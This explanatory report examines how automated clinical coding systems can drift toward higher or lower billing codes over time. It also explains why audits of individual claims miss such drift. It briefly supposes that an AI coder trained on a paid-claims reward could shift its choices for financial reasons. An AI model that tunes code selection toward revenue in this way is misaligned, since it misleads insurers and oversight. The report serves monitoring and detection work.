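# Monitoring automated clinical coding systems for drift in code selection over time

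## How clinical codes set payment and how software assigns them

Clinical coding turns a patient's medical record into standard codes, which hospitals and doctors put on the claims they send to insurers. In the United States, those codes largely determine how much the insurer pays. Clinicians and professional coders long did this work by hand, but software now does a growing share. A record often supports more than one code, and which one the software selects can change from one year to the next without breaking the rules. Monitoring for drift means looking for such a change across many claims at once, because an auditor who checks the same claims one by one may find nothing wrong with any of them.

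The two most important code sets are ICD-10-CM and CPT. ICD-10-CM, the American clinical version of the International Classification of Diseases, records what is wrong with the patient. CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains, records what the clinician did. ICD-10-CM is organized as a tree. Disorders of muscles, for example, divide into narrower headings until one branch ends at M62.830, muscle spasm of back. Only codes at the ends of branches are valid on a bill, and Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, count about 72,000 of them. Neighboring codes may differ only in which side of the body is affected or whether there is a complication.

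### Where a choice of code changes the payment

For an office visit, the coder chooses the visit level, also called the E/M level (for "evaluation and management"), a grade of complexity that usually runs from 2 to 5. The codes are 99212 to 99215 for a patient the practice already knows. Since a rule change in 2021, the level has depended on either the clinician's total time or the difficulty of the medical decision making. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how coders turn decision making into a code. They give one of four ratings to each of three elements: the problems the clinician addressed, the data the clinician reviewed, and the risk involved in managing the patient. The visit takes the highest level that at least two of the elements reach.

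Suppose a patient's only problem is high blood pressure, and the doctor renews a prescription and orders no tests. Managing a prescription drug makes the risk moderate, and the data rating is minimal. If the coder considers the illness stable, the problem rating is low, so the middle of the three ratings is low and the visit is a level 3. If the blood pressure is slightly higher than at the last visit, the coder may treat that as progression and rate the problem moderate, which makes the visit a level 4. In 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, pays $95.19 for the level 3 visit (99213) and $135.61 for the level 4 (99214), according to a table that the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2026) drew from the final payment rule. The difference is $40.42, or 42 percent. A level 5 visit pays $192.39. These are national figures before geographic adjustment.

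According to CodingIntel, a reference site for coders, the fee for a service is the sum of three relative values (for the clinician's work, the practice's expenses, and malpractice insurance) multiplied by a national conversion factor. TechTarget reported a 2026 factor of $33.40 for most clinicians. The relative values for code 99213 total 2.85, so its fee is 2.85 × $33.40, or $95.19.

Medicare pays hospitals one sum for a whole inpatient stay. It assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG) based on the main diagnosis and any surgery. Many groups are then split into severity tiers based on the patient's secondary diagnoses, some of which count as a complication or comorbidity (CC) and others as a major one (MCC). A single MCC is generally enough to put the stay in the top tier. To set the payment, Medicare multiplies the tier's relative weight by a base rate. The Wisconsin Hospital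 Association (2026) gives the federal operating rate as $6,752.61 for fiscal year 2026, with $6,967.87 proposed for the year that began on October 1, 2026. At the 2026 rate, an illustrative difference of 0.5 in weight between two tiers would change the payment by $3,376, even though the treatment may have been the same.

The groups also change. HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, from an association of hospital finance staff, lists 768 groups for fiscal 2027, down from 772 the year before, after 14 additions and 18 deletions. A hospital's mix of tiers can therefore shift in October for reasons unrelated to its coders.

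Risk scores adjust payments to health plans. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays an insurer a monthly amount for each member. The amount rises with the member's risk score, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) computes from age, sex and coded diagnoses. The current model groups 7,770 ICD-10-CM codes into 115 payment categories and drops 2,236 codes that its predecessor counted, according to a guide from GuideWell, an insurance group. CMS (2023) compared its revisions to the model with earlier ones that removed or reclassified codes appearing disproportionately often in Medicare Advantage.

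The boundary between a diagnosis that counts and one that does not can be fine. Mild recurrent major depression (F33.0) is among the codes that no longer count, while moderate or severe major depression has a category of its own. CMS puts the value of that category at $1,715 in predicted cost, although the estimate belongs to LEAD, a separate payment model outside Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) contains the figures needed to turn points of score into dollars. CMS divides the raw score by a normalization factor of 1.079 and then takes off 5.90 percent, to allow for the heavier coding of private plans. The average monthly cost of a person in traditional Medicare is $1,297.74. With that average standing in for the plan's base payment, a diagnosis that adds 0.1 to the raw score brings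 in

0.1 ÷ 1.079 × (1 − 0.059) × $1,297.74 ≈ $113 a month,

or about $1,358 a year. The true base varies with the county and the plan's bid.

Under CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), diagnoses from visits in 2026 determine the 2027 risk scores, and CMS applies the final scores around June 2028. The full effect of a coding change on payment may therefore not be known for two years.

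Some codes affect payment in more than one system. Norwood's *Calendar Year 2024 CMS HCC to CC/MCC Crosswalk* (2024), a consultancy's list of which diagnoses count in each system, classifies sepsis due to group A streptococcus as both an MCC for the hospital and a risk-score condition for the plan. Diphtheritic kidney disease counts as a CC but does not add to the risk score.

### Inside an automated coder

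An automated coder is software that proposes or assigns codes for a clinical record. It generates candidate codes from the note, usually along with structured data such as the patient's age and the tests ordered. Rule checks then remove or change candidates that conflict with the official guidelines, such as a code for a symptom when the disease causing it is already coded. The software attaches a measure of confidence to the remaining codes. Claims above a confidence threshold set by the operator go to billing without human review, and the rest go into a human coder's queue.

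ProFees, the visit-level coder that Nassar and colleagues built at Oracle for a production health-record system, follows much of this process. A large language model (GPT-4o, in the tests) first classifies the type of encounter. The system then retrieves three worked examples with similar notes and includes them in a second prompt, which rates the problems, data and risk. Critic prompts, one for each element, check the ratings against lists of common errors. The system makes three such runs and takes a majority vote on each element, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A fixed decision tree then applies the two-out-of-three rule and produces the code, with a written justification.

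When the runs produce no majority, ProFees takes the first value in the sorted list, which is the lowest. For example, three runs that rate an element 2, 3 and 4 yield a 2. Sorting the list in the opposite order would bias the coder upward on the notes where the model's ratings are least consistent.

Nassar and colleagues tested ProFees on 99 real outpatient encounters and reported differences in accuracy, but not the accuracy figures themselves. ProFees matched the reference code 33.73 percentage points more often than a bare prompt to the same model and 4.73 points more often than the best single prompt, a difference of about five encounters. The paper gives ProFees's lead over a commercial rule-based tool as 36.85 points in the results and 30.61 in the conclusion. The larger figure fits the data, because the commercial tool scored 3.12 points below the bare prompt. The smaller figure comes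 from subtracting 3.12 from 33.73 instead of adding it.

The reference codes also deserve some caution because they came from one in-house expert, who had disagreed with the professional coders' final codes on 56 percent of the encounters used for development. ProFees could retrieve that expert's worked examples from the other test visits, which the plain prompts could not, so part of its lead may come from imitating the expert's judgment more closely. The published accuracy counts only exact matches and treats a code one level too high the same as one level too low, so it cannot show whether ProFees errs more often in one direction.

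Yuan and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and Amazon, added a separate verification step to the automated assignment of diagnosis codes. Their pipeline generates codes, then lists related codes for each one, including those under the same heading, those under neighboring headings, and those that the official index links to it. A model then rereads the note and picks the best fit from the expanded list. Two experts coded each of 207 outpatient notes, an arbitrator settled their disagreements, and 120 of the notes served as the test set. The researchers measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of proposed codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the system found.

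Verification helped the weaker coders. It raised the score of Anthropic's small model Haiku 3 from 41.6 to 47.2, and that of PLM-ICD, an older specialized system, from 24.8 to 29.4. A version of Haiku 3 trained further on 67 notes improved only slightly (56.9 to 57.6), and the stronger Sonnet 3.5 did not improve (55.6 to 55.5), probably because the verifier also makes mistakes. In a separate trial where the right code was always on the full list, the best prompt achieved 82.2 percent accuracy, so a verifier of that quality can replace correct codes with wrong ones as well as fix errors. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the kinds of error they make are more informative than their scores, which are a poor guide to how well current systems perform.

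Many of the errors were near misses, such as I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) where the right code was I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure). Heart failure raises a risk score, so this error affects payment. Other near misses, such as coding left knee pain as right knee pain, did not. The models also tended to overcode by adding codes for symptoms that a coded disease already explained, and for conditions the doctor only suspected, which outpatient rules do not allow. In one case, a model misread an ordinary hemoglobin result as hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and gave the patient a diabetes code. Yuan and colleagues consider overcoding less serious than missing codes because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one, but this applies only if a human coder reviews the list.

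### How much the software does alone, and how widely it is in use

The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of CPT revised in May 2026, sorts medical AI into three classes by its output. Assistive software supplies relevant data without deriving a score or category from them or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a score or category, such as a risk index, and leaves the conclusion to the clinician. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion by itself, at one of three levels. At Level I, a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. At Level III, the software starts the action by itself and a clinician oversees the results.

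Appendix S covers clinical services, so it applies to billing software only by analogy. A tool that highlights the passages a coder should read would be assistive, and one that rates the complexity of a visit but proposes no code would be augmentative. A tool that proposes a finished code for a person to approve comes closest to autonomous Level I, but Nassar and colleagues call ProFees assistive because physicians and coders keep the final responsibility. Coders usually use "autonomous" more narrowly, for software whose claims go out without human review, which corresponds to Levels II and III. The distinction matters for drift because a human reviewer who regularly overrules the software dampens a change in its choices, an effect that is lost if the reviewer approves whatever it proposes.

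Adoption figures rarely separate automated coders from ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note that is later coded. The most recent official account is *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It describes tools that suggest codes for human coders to review as "already in widespread use" and autonomous assignment as a newer capability. It cites an AMA survey in which the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The survey question combined scribes with automated coders, and the clinicians who answered it may not know what software their billing office runs.

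Adoption appears to be higher among large institutions. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which reports on a workshop with health systems, insurers and technology firms, calls scribes and automated coding tools "now standard across health systems." That statement is based on a survey of large health systems, all of which reported adopting AI for clinical documentation. The survey is stronger evidence about note-taking than about coding, and "adopting" could mean anything from a trial in one clinic to use by every doctor.

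Neither organization reports what share of hospitals use autonomous coders or what share of claims they code. GAO cites one developer's statement that its software coded with more than 95 percent accuracy at one five-hospital health system and cut the emergency departments' annual coding costs by over $1 million. GAO warns that few independent studies of accuracy exist. On this evidence, code suggestion under human review is common, scribes are spreading quickly, and the extent of fully autonomous billing is unknown.

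### Upcoding, coding intensity and selection drift

Upcoding means billing a higher code than the record supports. An auditor can find it in an individual claim by checking the chart. A code is defensible if the record and the official guidelines support it, even if another code is also defensible. A case is ambiguous if the record supports two or more codes that differ in complexity or payment.

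Coding intensity is how much complexity or severity the codes report for a given group of patients. High intensity does not imply that any claim is wrong. Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that AI could make it grow faster and so raise costs "even if accurate." Intensity is hard to measure separately because sicker patients also raise the totals. CMS (2026) expects its payments to Medicare Advantage plans to rise by 2.48 percent in 2027, or by 4.98 percent with the trend in risk scores included. It attributes that trend to population changes and coding practices but does not say how much each contributes. The case-mix index, a standard gauge of how costly a hospital's patients are to treat, has the same problem. The index in the files on CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* comes from the DRGs that hospitals billed, so a change in coding can change it even if the patients stay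 the same.

Selection drift is a change over time in which defensible code a coder chooses for the same kind of record. For example, the notes from 100 visits for high blood pressure might all leave open whether the illness is stable. If the automated coder assigns level 4 to 40 of them in January and to 50 of 100 equivalent visits in December, coding intensity has risen through selection drift, without any upcoding. A documentation change can also raise the level while the coder's habits stay fixed. If an ambient scribe begins to record that the doctor read a specialist's letter and two test results, those three items raise the data rating to moderate, and the visit reaches level 4 whether or not the coder considers the illness stable. It would be upcoding to bill level 4 when the illness was plainly stable and the doctor reviewed nothing and prescribed nothing.

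At 2026 rates, the ten extra level 4 visits add $404 to the bill for every hundred visits. The software can also drift toward the lower-paying of two defensible codes. The practice then loses money, and the insurer has little reason to investigate.

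## How codes can rise while every claim stays defensible

Selection drift is possible because trained people can read the same record and choose different codes, each with a good reason. Oubre, a physician who writes a newsletter on coding, describes a fracture visit that the treating doctor billed as a level 4. Everyone agreed on what had happened at the visit, but a coder thought the note showed only an uncomplicated injury and lowered the visit to level 3, and an auditor backed the coder. In the official table that Nassar and colleagues reproduce, an uncomplicated injury rates low and a complicated one moderate. Oubre sided with the doctor. He reasoned that the injury was complicated because the doctor had assessed more than the injured bone, checking blood flow and sensation beyond the break. He did not fault the coder for concluding otherwise.

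### Trained coders disagree about identical notes

Such disputes are common. In 2002 PsychiatryOnline reported a survey in which researchers sent six hypothetical office-visit notes to 300 certified coders. The 136 who replied agreed on the right code 58.7 percent of the time, ranging from 50 to 70 percent depending on the note. Relias Media's *Journal Reviews* summarizes a study from the same year at a Michigan hospital system, where coding agencies that worked on emergency charts had only poor to fair agreement with each other and produced significantly different distributions of visit codes. The difference in distributions matters more for drift, because random disagreement would mostly cancel out over many charts and leave each agency with a similar mix of levels. A different mix suggests that some agencies consistently coded higher than others.

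Physicians Practice's *boost your coding confidence*, an undated trade-magazine article, suggests how this happens. When a note was ambiguous, some members of a panel of coders made aggressive assumptions about what the doctor had probably done. Others assumed nothing and coded lower. For one patient with a history of breast cancer, the panel could not tell whether the visit was a level 2, 3 or 4.

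The 2002 results predate the 2021 change in the rules for office visits, but the disagreement has continued under the new rules. Nassar and colleagues found a 56 percent mismatch between the expert and the professional coders.

None of these figures separates mistakes from legitimate differences. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, tried to do so for diagnosis codes. They used 110 outpatient notes from the public ACI-Bench collection. Two teams had already coded the notes independently, one of them for the study by Yuan and colleagues. For each note, Shing and colleagues divided the number of codes that both teams assigned by the number of different codes that either team assigned. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, averaged 73 percent.

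Two clinical coders then marked every code as defensible or not and gave a written reason for each rejection. They accepted 202 of one team's 225 codes and 197 of the other's 228. After the researchers removed the rejected codes, agreement rose only to 77 percent, so unsupported codes explained about 4 of the 27 points of disagreement.

In one of the notes, the two teams had no code in common. They chose different codes for the patient's constipation, and one team added a code for vaccination status while the other added one for quadriplegia. The auditor considered all four codes defensible.

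Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining 23 points to style, which probably overstates the role of style. The auditors judged only the codes on each list and did not look for missing ones. They did not have to decide, for example, whether a coder may leave out quadriplegia when a patient comes in about constipation. If a team overlooked a condition it should have coded, that error counts here as a difference in style.

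### Guidelines limit the choice and style makes it

Shing and colleagues write the coding task as a probability:

p(code | note, style)

The chance that a coder assigns a given code depends on both the note and the coder's style. Most research on automated coding leaves out style and treats the note as if it determined the codes. When style is included, the guidelines determine which codes are possible, and style determines how the probability is divided among them. Suppose the note for a high blood pressure visit does not settle whether the illness is stable. The guidelines exclude billing levels 2 and 5. A cautious coder might then choose level 3 in eight out of ten such visits, while a more assertive one might choose level 4 just as often.

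To measure style, the researchers wrote a rubric with ten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. Six concern diagnoses:

- how many of the patient's problems to code
- how far to infer a diagnosis that the doctor did not name
- whether to add administrative codes
- how specific a code to prefer
- whether a condition must be under active management to count
- how many accompanying illnesses to include

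The other four concern procedure codes. They cover the evidence needed to bill a procedure, the use of billing modifiers, the number of diagnoses linked to each procedure, and the choice of visit level. The visit-level scale runs from "lowest defensible" to "highest supportable."

A language model scored 150 coded notes from each of five data sources, and the researchers averaged the scores into a profile for each source. They turned each profile into a few paragraphs of instructions, which they placed before the note in the prompt of an automated coder running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For example, a score of 1 on the first dimension became an instruction to code only the chief complaint, and a 5 became an instruction to code every problem in the record. They did not train the coder's model any further.

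The researchers then used the F1 score to compare the coder's diagnosis codes with the human codes for each source. "Matched" means the coder received the profile of the source it was coding.

| Instructions | Outpatient, from conversations | Outpatient, hospital records | Shared notes, team 1 | Shared notes, team 2 | Inpatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style | 44.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
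| Matched style | 59.1 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| All scores at 1 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
| All scores at 5 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 38.4 |

A matched style raised the score by 15 to 26 points on the outpatient notes, and the all-5 style lowered it by 10 to 21 points on every source. The researchers also tried the style instructions with three other prompting methods, including the verification pipeline of Yuan and colleagues. The four methods averaged between 39 and 49 without a style and between 52 and 56 with a matched style, so the instructions made more difference than the choice of method.

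Some of the gain came simply from listing fewer conditions. On the outpatient hospital records, the minimal all-1 profile gained 22 points, compared with 26 for the matched profile. The coders of those records had listed few conditions, and a model with no instructions listed too many.

The evidence is weaker for visit levels, which fall under the procedure codes. A matched style raised the F1 score for procedure codes by 5.4 points on one source and lowered it by 1.6 on the other. The two sources had the same average score on the visit-level scale (3.1), so there was almost no natural variation in the preference that matters most for visit levels. The extreme profiles had a large effect, and on one source the all-5 profile cut the F1 score from 60.2 to 5.6. But those profiles changed all ten dimensions at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the visit-level preference.

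Matched style did not help on inpatient notes either. Shing and colleagues suspect the rubric is the reason. They designed it for outpatient notes, which averaged 2.3 codes each, while the hospital stays averaged 14.5.

The most important gap is that nobody checked whether the model's codes were defensible under the extreme styles, because the auditors reviewed only the two human teams' codes. Some of the model's codes probably were not defensible, since a coder that infers diagnoses from lab results and lists every condition in the record will sometimes go beyond what the rules allow. The researchers acknowledge that some of their preferences border on noncompliance.

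Two findings support the mechanism. Competent human coders can differ widely while each code stays defensible, and the experiments with the model show that a few paragraphs of text can greatly shift an automated coder's choices. The rubric does not connect these findings well, because the two human teams had nearly identical average profiles even though they disagreed on a quarter of their codes. The study is also a preprint from a single company, and two of its five data sources are private.

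### The arithmetic of a rise

A short formula shows how much a change in choices can add. Suppose a practice bills every established patient's visit at level 3 or level 4. Its visits fall into three groups: those that clearly merit level 4, those that clearly merit level 3, and ambiguous ones. Then

H = c + m·q

where H is the share of all visits billed at the higher level, c is the share that clearly merits it, m is the ambiguous share, and q is how often the coder chooses the higher level in an ambiguous case.

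In this illustration, a practice has 100,000 visits a year, and c and m are both 30 percent. Nobody has measured m for an automated coder in use. If the coder chooses the higher level in half of the ambiguous cases, q is 50 percent and H is 30 + 30 × 0.5, or 45 percent. If q rises to 70 percent the next year, H becomes 30 + 30 × 0.7, or 51 percent. The practice then bills 6,000 more visits at level 4, although its patients and notes have not changed and the record supports every claim.

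The two levels differ by $40.42 at the 2026 Medicare rates from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The table below shows the effect of a rise and of an equal fall, assuming that Medicare pays for every visit and the coder makes no errors.

| q | Visits billed at level 4 | Total payment | Claims the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39,000 | $11,095,380 | 100% |
| 50% | 45,000 | $11,337,900 | 100% |
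| 70% | 51,000 | $11,580,420 | 100% |

The rise from 50 to 70 percent adds $242,520, or 2.1 percent of the total. *Medicare Physician Payments*, an overview from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that Medicare's rates for most physicians fall by an average of 2.31 percent in 2027. If both codes fell by that average, the same shift would add about $237,000, almost enough to make up for the cut.

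The formula also applies to hospital stays, where fewer cases may be ambiguous but each is worth more. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 stays, and in 10 percent of them a secondary diagnosis that would raise the severity tier is open to judgment. A rise in q from 50 to 70 percent moves 200 stays into the higher tier. At the previous section's illustrative difference of $3,376 per stay, that comes to $675,200.

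The ambiguous share limits how far a coder's choices can move the total. If only 5 percent of the 100,000 visits were ambiguous, the same change in q would affect 1,000 visits instead of 6,000. Even a coder that always chose the higher level could not raise H above c + m, which is 60 percent in the example.

We cannot tell from H alone which part of the formula has changed. H would also reach 51 percent if patients became sicker and c rose to 36 percent, with q still at 50. The same would happen if fuller notes turned some clear level 3 visits into ambiguous ones, raising m from 30 to 42 percent, because 30 + 42 × 0.5 is also 51.

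Even q is an average over different kinds of cases. Suppose a coder chooses the higher level in 40 percent of ambiguous blood-pressure visits and in 80 percent of ambiguous injuries. With equal numbers of each, q is 60 percent. If injuries grow to three quarters of the ambiguous cases, q rises to 70 percent even though the coder treats each kind as before. Running the same stored notes through the coder again avoids this problem because the mix of cases stays fixed.

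### Why an audit of single claims misses the change

In an ambiguous case, the record supports whichever code the coder chose, so a claim can fail an audit only if the coder gets a clear case wrong. If the coder in the example gets 2 percent of its 70,000 clear visits wrong, 1,400 claims fail and 98.6 percent of all claims pass. That pass rate is the same whether q is 30, 50 or 70 percent, so it would not reveal a change in q even if the auditor checked all 100,000 claims.

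Operators often measure accuracy in a different way, by having an expert assign one reference code to each note and counting exact matches. Here q does affect the result, but in a misleading way. Let r be the share of ambiguous cases in which the expert chooses the higher code. If the expert and the software make their choices in these cases independently, they agree in a share of them equal to

q·r + (1 − q)(1 − r).

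Suppose the expert chooses the higher code in 70 percent of ambiguous cases. When q is 50 percent, the expert and the software agree on half of them. When q rises to 70 percent, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. If the software handles all the clear cases correctly, its measured accuracy rises from 85 to 87.4 percent, and the operator would see the drift as an improvement. If the expert instead chose the higher code in only 30 percent of ambiguous cases, accuracy would fall to 82.6 percent, and the same drift would look like more errors. If the expert chose each code equally often, accuracy would stay at 85 percent.

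Real auditors are stricter than the formula assumes. The auditor in Oubre's case rejected a level 4 code that Oubre considered justified. If an auditor rejects one in ten of the higher codes billed for ambiguous cases, rejections increase from 1,500 to 2,100 per 100,000 visits as q rises from 50 to 70 percent. In a sample of 200 claims, the auditor would expect three rejections before the drift and about four after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

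A fall in q is just as hard to detect. If q fell from 50 to 30 percent, the practice would lose $242,520 a year, but an auditor would still find every level 3 claim properly supported.

Nassar and colleagues cite an estimate that Florida practices undercode nearly 9 percent of primary care visits, or 2.6 million a year, at a cost of about $114 million. That is about $44 a visit, close to the difference between levels 3 and 4. An auditor looking for undercoding could find a visit that clearly merited the higher level, but would have nothing to correct where both levels were defensible.

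### Whether the highest supportable code is the correct one

A coding manager might object that a rise in q is not a problem, because the highest code the record supports is the correct code, and software that chooses it more often is becoming more accurate.

The profession's own rules lend the view some support. AHIMA's *American Health Information Management Association Standards of Ethical Coding* (2016) tell coders to select codes so that their organization receives "the optimal reimbursement to which the facility is legally entitled." A coder who habitually chose the lower of two defensible codes would have trouble meeting that standard. Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which federal law makes binding, coders must also report diagnoses "to the highest level of specificity documented in the medical record." (NCHS is the National Center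 for Health Statistics.)

But a more specific code does not always pay more. Under the guidelines, coders should also code each encounter "to the level of certainty known for that encounter." If a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia without establishing the type, the unspecified code is the right one. The guidelines cover diagnosis codes, so they do not determine whether an office visit is a level 3 or a level 4.

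Medicare's guidance on visit levels has supported the objection less. In 2004 the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) quoted the Medicare manual of the time, which made medical necessity "the overarching criterion for payment." Under that wording, a doctor should not bill a higher level when a lower one is warranted, or choose a level mainly by the amount of documentation. This clearly rules out raising a level just because the note is longer, but it is less helpful for Oubre's fracture, where the disagreement was about which level the care warranted.

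The ethics standards also contain rules that discourage upward coding. Coders may report only codes that the record "clearly and consistently" supports, and may not report a code to produce a desired effect on the results. When a record is ambiguous, AHIMA expects the coder to send a query asking the clinician what it means. The CMS and NCHS guidelines require a query in several situations, such as when a clinician writes "urosepsis," a term that has no code of its own.

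A query to the doctor can resolve doubt about the facts, such as whether the patient's blood pressure has worsened when the note is unclear. Once the doctor answers, the visit is no longer ambiguous. An automated coder that never sends queries decides all such cases itself, which keeps m larger than it needs to be. Some ambiguity would remain even with queries, because they cannot resolve doubt about how a rule applies. Everyone in Oubre's dispute knew what the doctor had examined, but they still disagreed about whether the injury counted as complicated.

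Australia has had a similar argument about hospital coding. According to IHACPA (2022), the government body that sets prices for the country's public hospitals, technical advisers asked for a revision of the ethics standards for coders because they were concerned that coders were under pressure to reach "better" payment groups for financial reasons. IHACPA also states that auditors should not use the ethics standards as a basis for coding audits. A hospital's coders could therefore favor higher-paying groups in ambiguous cases without failing an audit, even if the profession disapproved.

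The objection is right that a high q can be proper, but that does not explain why q changed. A coder who believed the higher defensible code was always correct would keep q at 100 percent. A coder who read "clearly" strictly, and refused the higher code whenever there was doubt, would keep it at zero. Applying either rule consistently would not move q from 50 percent to 70 percent in a year. Whichever code was right, payments changed for a reason unrelated to the patients. If the higher code was right all along, the practice underbilled 15,000 visits in the first year and 9,000 in the second. If the lower code was right, it overbilled 15,000 visits in the first year and 21,000 in the second.

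AHIMA's standards also call for written internal coding policies that do not conflict with the official rules. A practice could use one to decide, for example, whether checking sensation beyond a fracture makes the injury complicated. Its coders, human or automated, could then apply the same answer to every such visit, and an auditor could check whether they did.

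## What makes an automated coder's choices change over time

A written policy keeps q steady only while the software that applies it stays the same, and that software usually changes before long. Operators replace the model, edit its instructions or retrain it on recent claims. The clinical notes and the official codes change too. A shift in one human coder's habits affects only that person's claims, but a software change can immediately affect every claim the system codes.

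Frank Cohen, a statistician at the consultancy VMG Health, argues in ICD10monitor's *The Algorithm Coded Claim* that human mistakes show up in claims data as noise and an algorithm's mistakes as a pattern. But human mistakes can also form a pattern, because coders can drift together. *Administrative health data validity* compares hospital discharge codes with chart reviews for 17 conditions. The average gap in prevalence between the two was 2.1 percentage points in 2003, 7.6 in 2015 and 6.3 in 2022, as coders left more conditions out. The researchers suspect this happened because patient numbers rose and coders had too little time for each chart. That shift took years, whereas an operator can change an automated coder in an afternoon by installing new software.

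Some possible causes change q abruptly on a single date, others change it gradually over months, and a few affect only one family of codes.

### New models, prompts and thresholds

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 language models on matching 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese to a classification for primary care. Every model received the same prompt and the same lists of candidate codes. Always choosing the first candidate gave an F1 score of 0.804, and the best model reached 0.874. GPT-4o scored 0.765 when it saw ten candidates and 0.807 when it saw 100, while GPT-4.1-nano fell from 0.817 to 0.783. An operator can therefore change a coder's selections by lengthening the candidate list, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

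F1 does not show whether a model assigns more codes or fewer, but precision and recall together do. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, two models coded the same 500 notes and found almost the same share of the correct codes (83 and 84 percent). But only 59 percent of the codes from Llama 3.3-70B were correct, compared with 90 percent of those from gpt-oss-120B. These figures imply that Llama assigned about 141 codes for every 100 in the reference, and gpt-oss about 93. A clinic that switched from Llama to gpt-oss would immediately see its count of these codes drop by about a third. Most of that drop would come from removing errors, which is not selection drift, but switching models can change choices between defensible codes just as abruptly.

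A new model causes a step change in code selection on its release date at every site that uses it. If the operator installs it site by site, the changes occur on the installation dates instead, which makes the cause easier to recognize.

Prompt edits also produce step changes in a coder's choices. Style instructions can cause large changes, and so can edits unrelated to style. When Nassar and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it matched the reference visit code 19.2 percentage points more often. Adding more of the patient's record brought the total gain to 29 points. They did not report how either change affected the average visit code level.

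Even a change meant to make the coder more consistent can move q. ProFees takes a majority vote over three runs, a number Nassar and colleagues chose to limit cost after trying one, three and five. Suppose only one element of an ambiguous visit is in doubt, and each run independently has a 60 percent chance of rating it high enough for level 4. A majority of three runs will then choose level 4 in 64.8 percent of such visits, and a majority of five in 68.3 percent, because voting makes the more likely answer even more likely. In this example, an operator who later moved from three runs to five would raise q by 3.5 percentage points without changing the model or the prompt.

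The confidence threshold works differently, because it changes who decides. Let a be the share of ambiguous cases that the software settles, s how often the software chooses the higher code in them, and h how often human coders do so in the rest. Then

q = a·s + (1 − a)·h.

Suppose the software assigns level 4 to 60 percent of the ambiguous visits it codes, and human coders assign it to 40 percent of theirs. If the software codes half of the ambiguous visits, 50 percent of them are billed at level 4. If the operator lowers the threshold and the software codes 80 percent of them, the level 4 share rises to 56 percent, although neither the software nor the human coders have changed their habits. With 30,000 ambiguous visits a year, that is 1,800 more at level 4. The level 4 share jumps on the same day that the human queue shrinks. No published study appears to have measured how a threshold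 change affects the codes billed.

### Reviewers who accept more suggestions

The formula also applies when human reviewers come to rely on the software. As they overrule it less often, a rises and q moves toward s. Nassar and colleagues warn of this risk, known as automation bias, in their own product.

The closest measurement comes from *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, a 13-week randomized trial with hospital coders. Use of the AI-assisted workflow rose from 37.26 to 90.59 percent over the trial. If the software's suggestion had determined the code in every case in that workflow, and s and h were again 60 and 40 percent, q would have risen from 47 to 58 percent.

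That calculation gives an upper limit, because a coder can use the workflow and still reject the suggested code. The researchers also caution that monthly claims for long stays can distort the adoption rate. To measure the effect properly, an operator would need to record how often reviewers accept suggestions to code higher and how often they accept suggestions to code lower. The effect should appear as a slope that flattens as acceptance nears its ceiling and a fall in the share of suggestions that reviewers edit.

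### Retraining on the coder's own output

Developers often retrain a coder as more records become available. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes CODEXA, a hospital coder still in validation. Its developers trained successive models on 25,000 intensive-care episodes, then 200,000 episodes, then 500,000 from all services. Once a system like this is in routine use, later training sets will include codes it proposed, unless the developers remove them.

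Retraining on accepted codes does not by itself raise q. If a coder chooses level 4 for 55 percent of visits of a certain kind, and the next version learns to reproduce that mix, q stays at 55 percent. But if the software always returns the most likely code, a slight majority for level 4 in the training data becomes level 4 every time, and the next version learns from records that contain no other answer. For that kind of visit, q jumps to 100 percent and later retraining keeps it there. If the original coders slightly favored level 3, q falls to zero instead.

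Developers can also train a model with rewards, by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) tested this on diagnosis codes, rewarding the model for matching the reference codes. For the 50 most common codes, where the model already did well after ordinary training, rewards mainly changed the balance between adding wrong codes and missing right ones. A reward based on paid claims could shift that balance for financial reasons, but the study did not test one.

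### How one-sided feedback raises q

Users mainly report the mistakes that cost them money. A hospital's revenue staff look for charges the coder missed, and an insurer challenges codes it considers too high. If the operator retrains the coder on both kinds of correction, the coder's choices will shift toward whichever side gets more of its corrections accepted.

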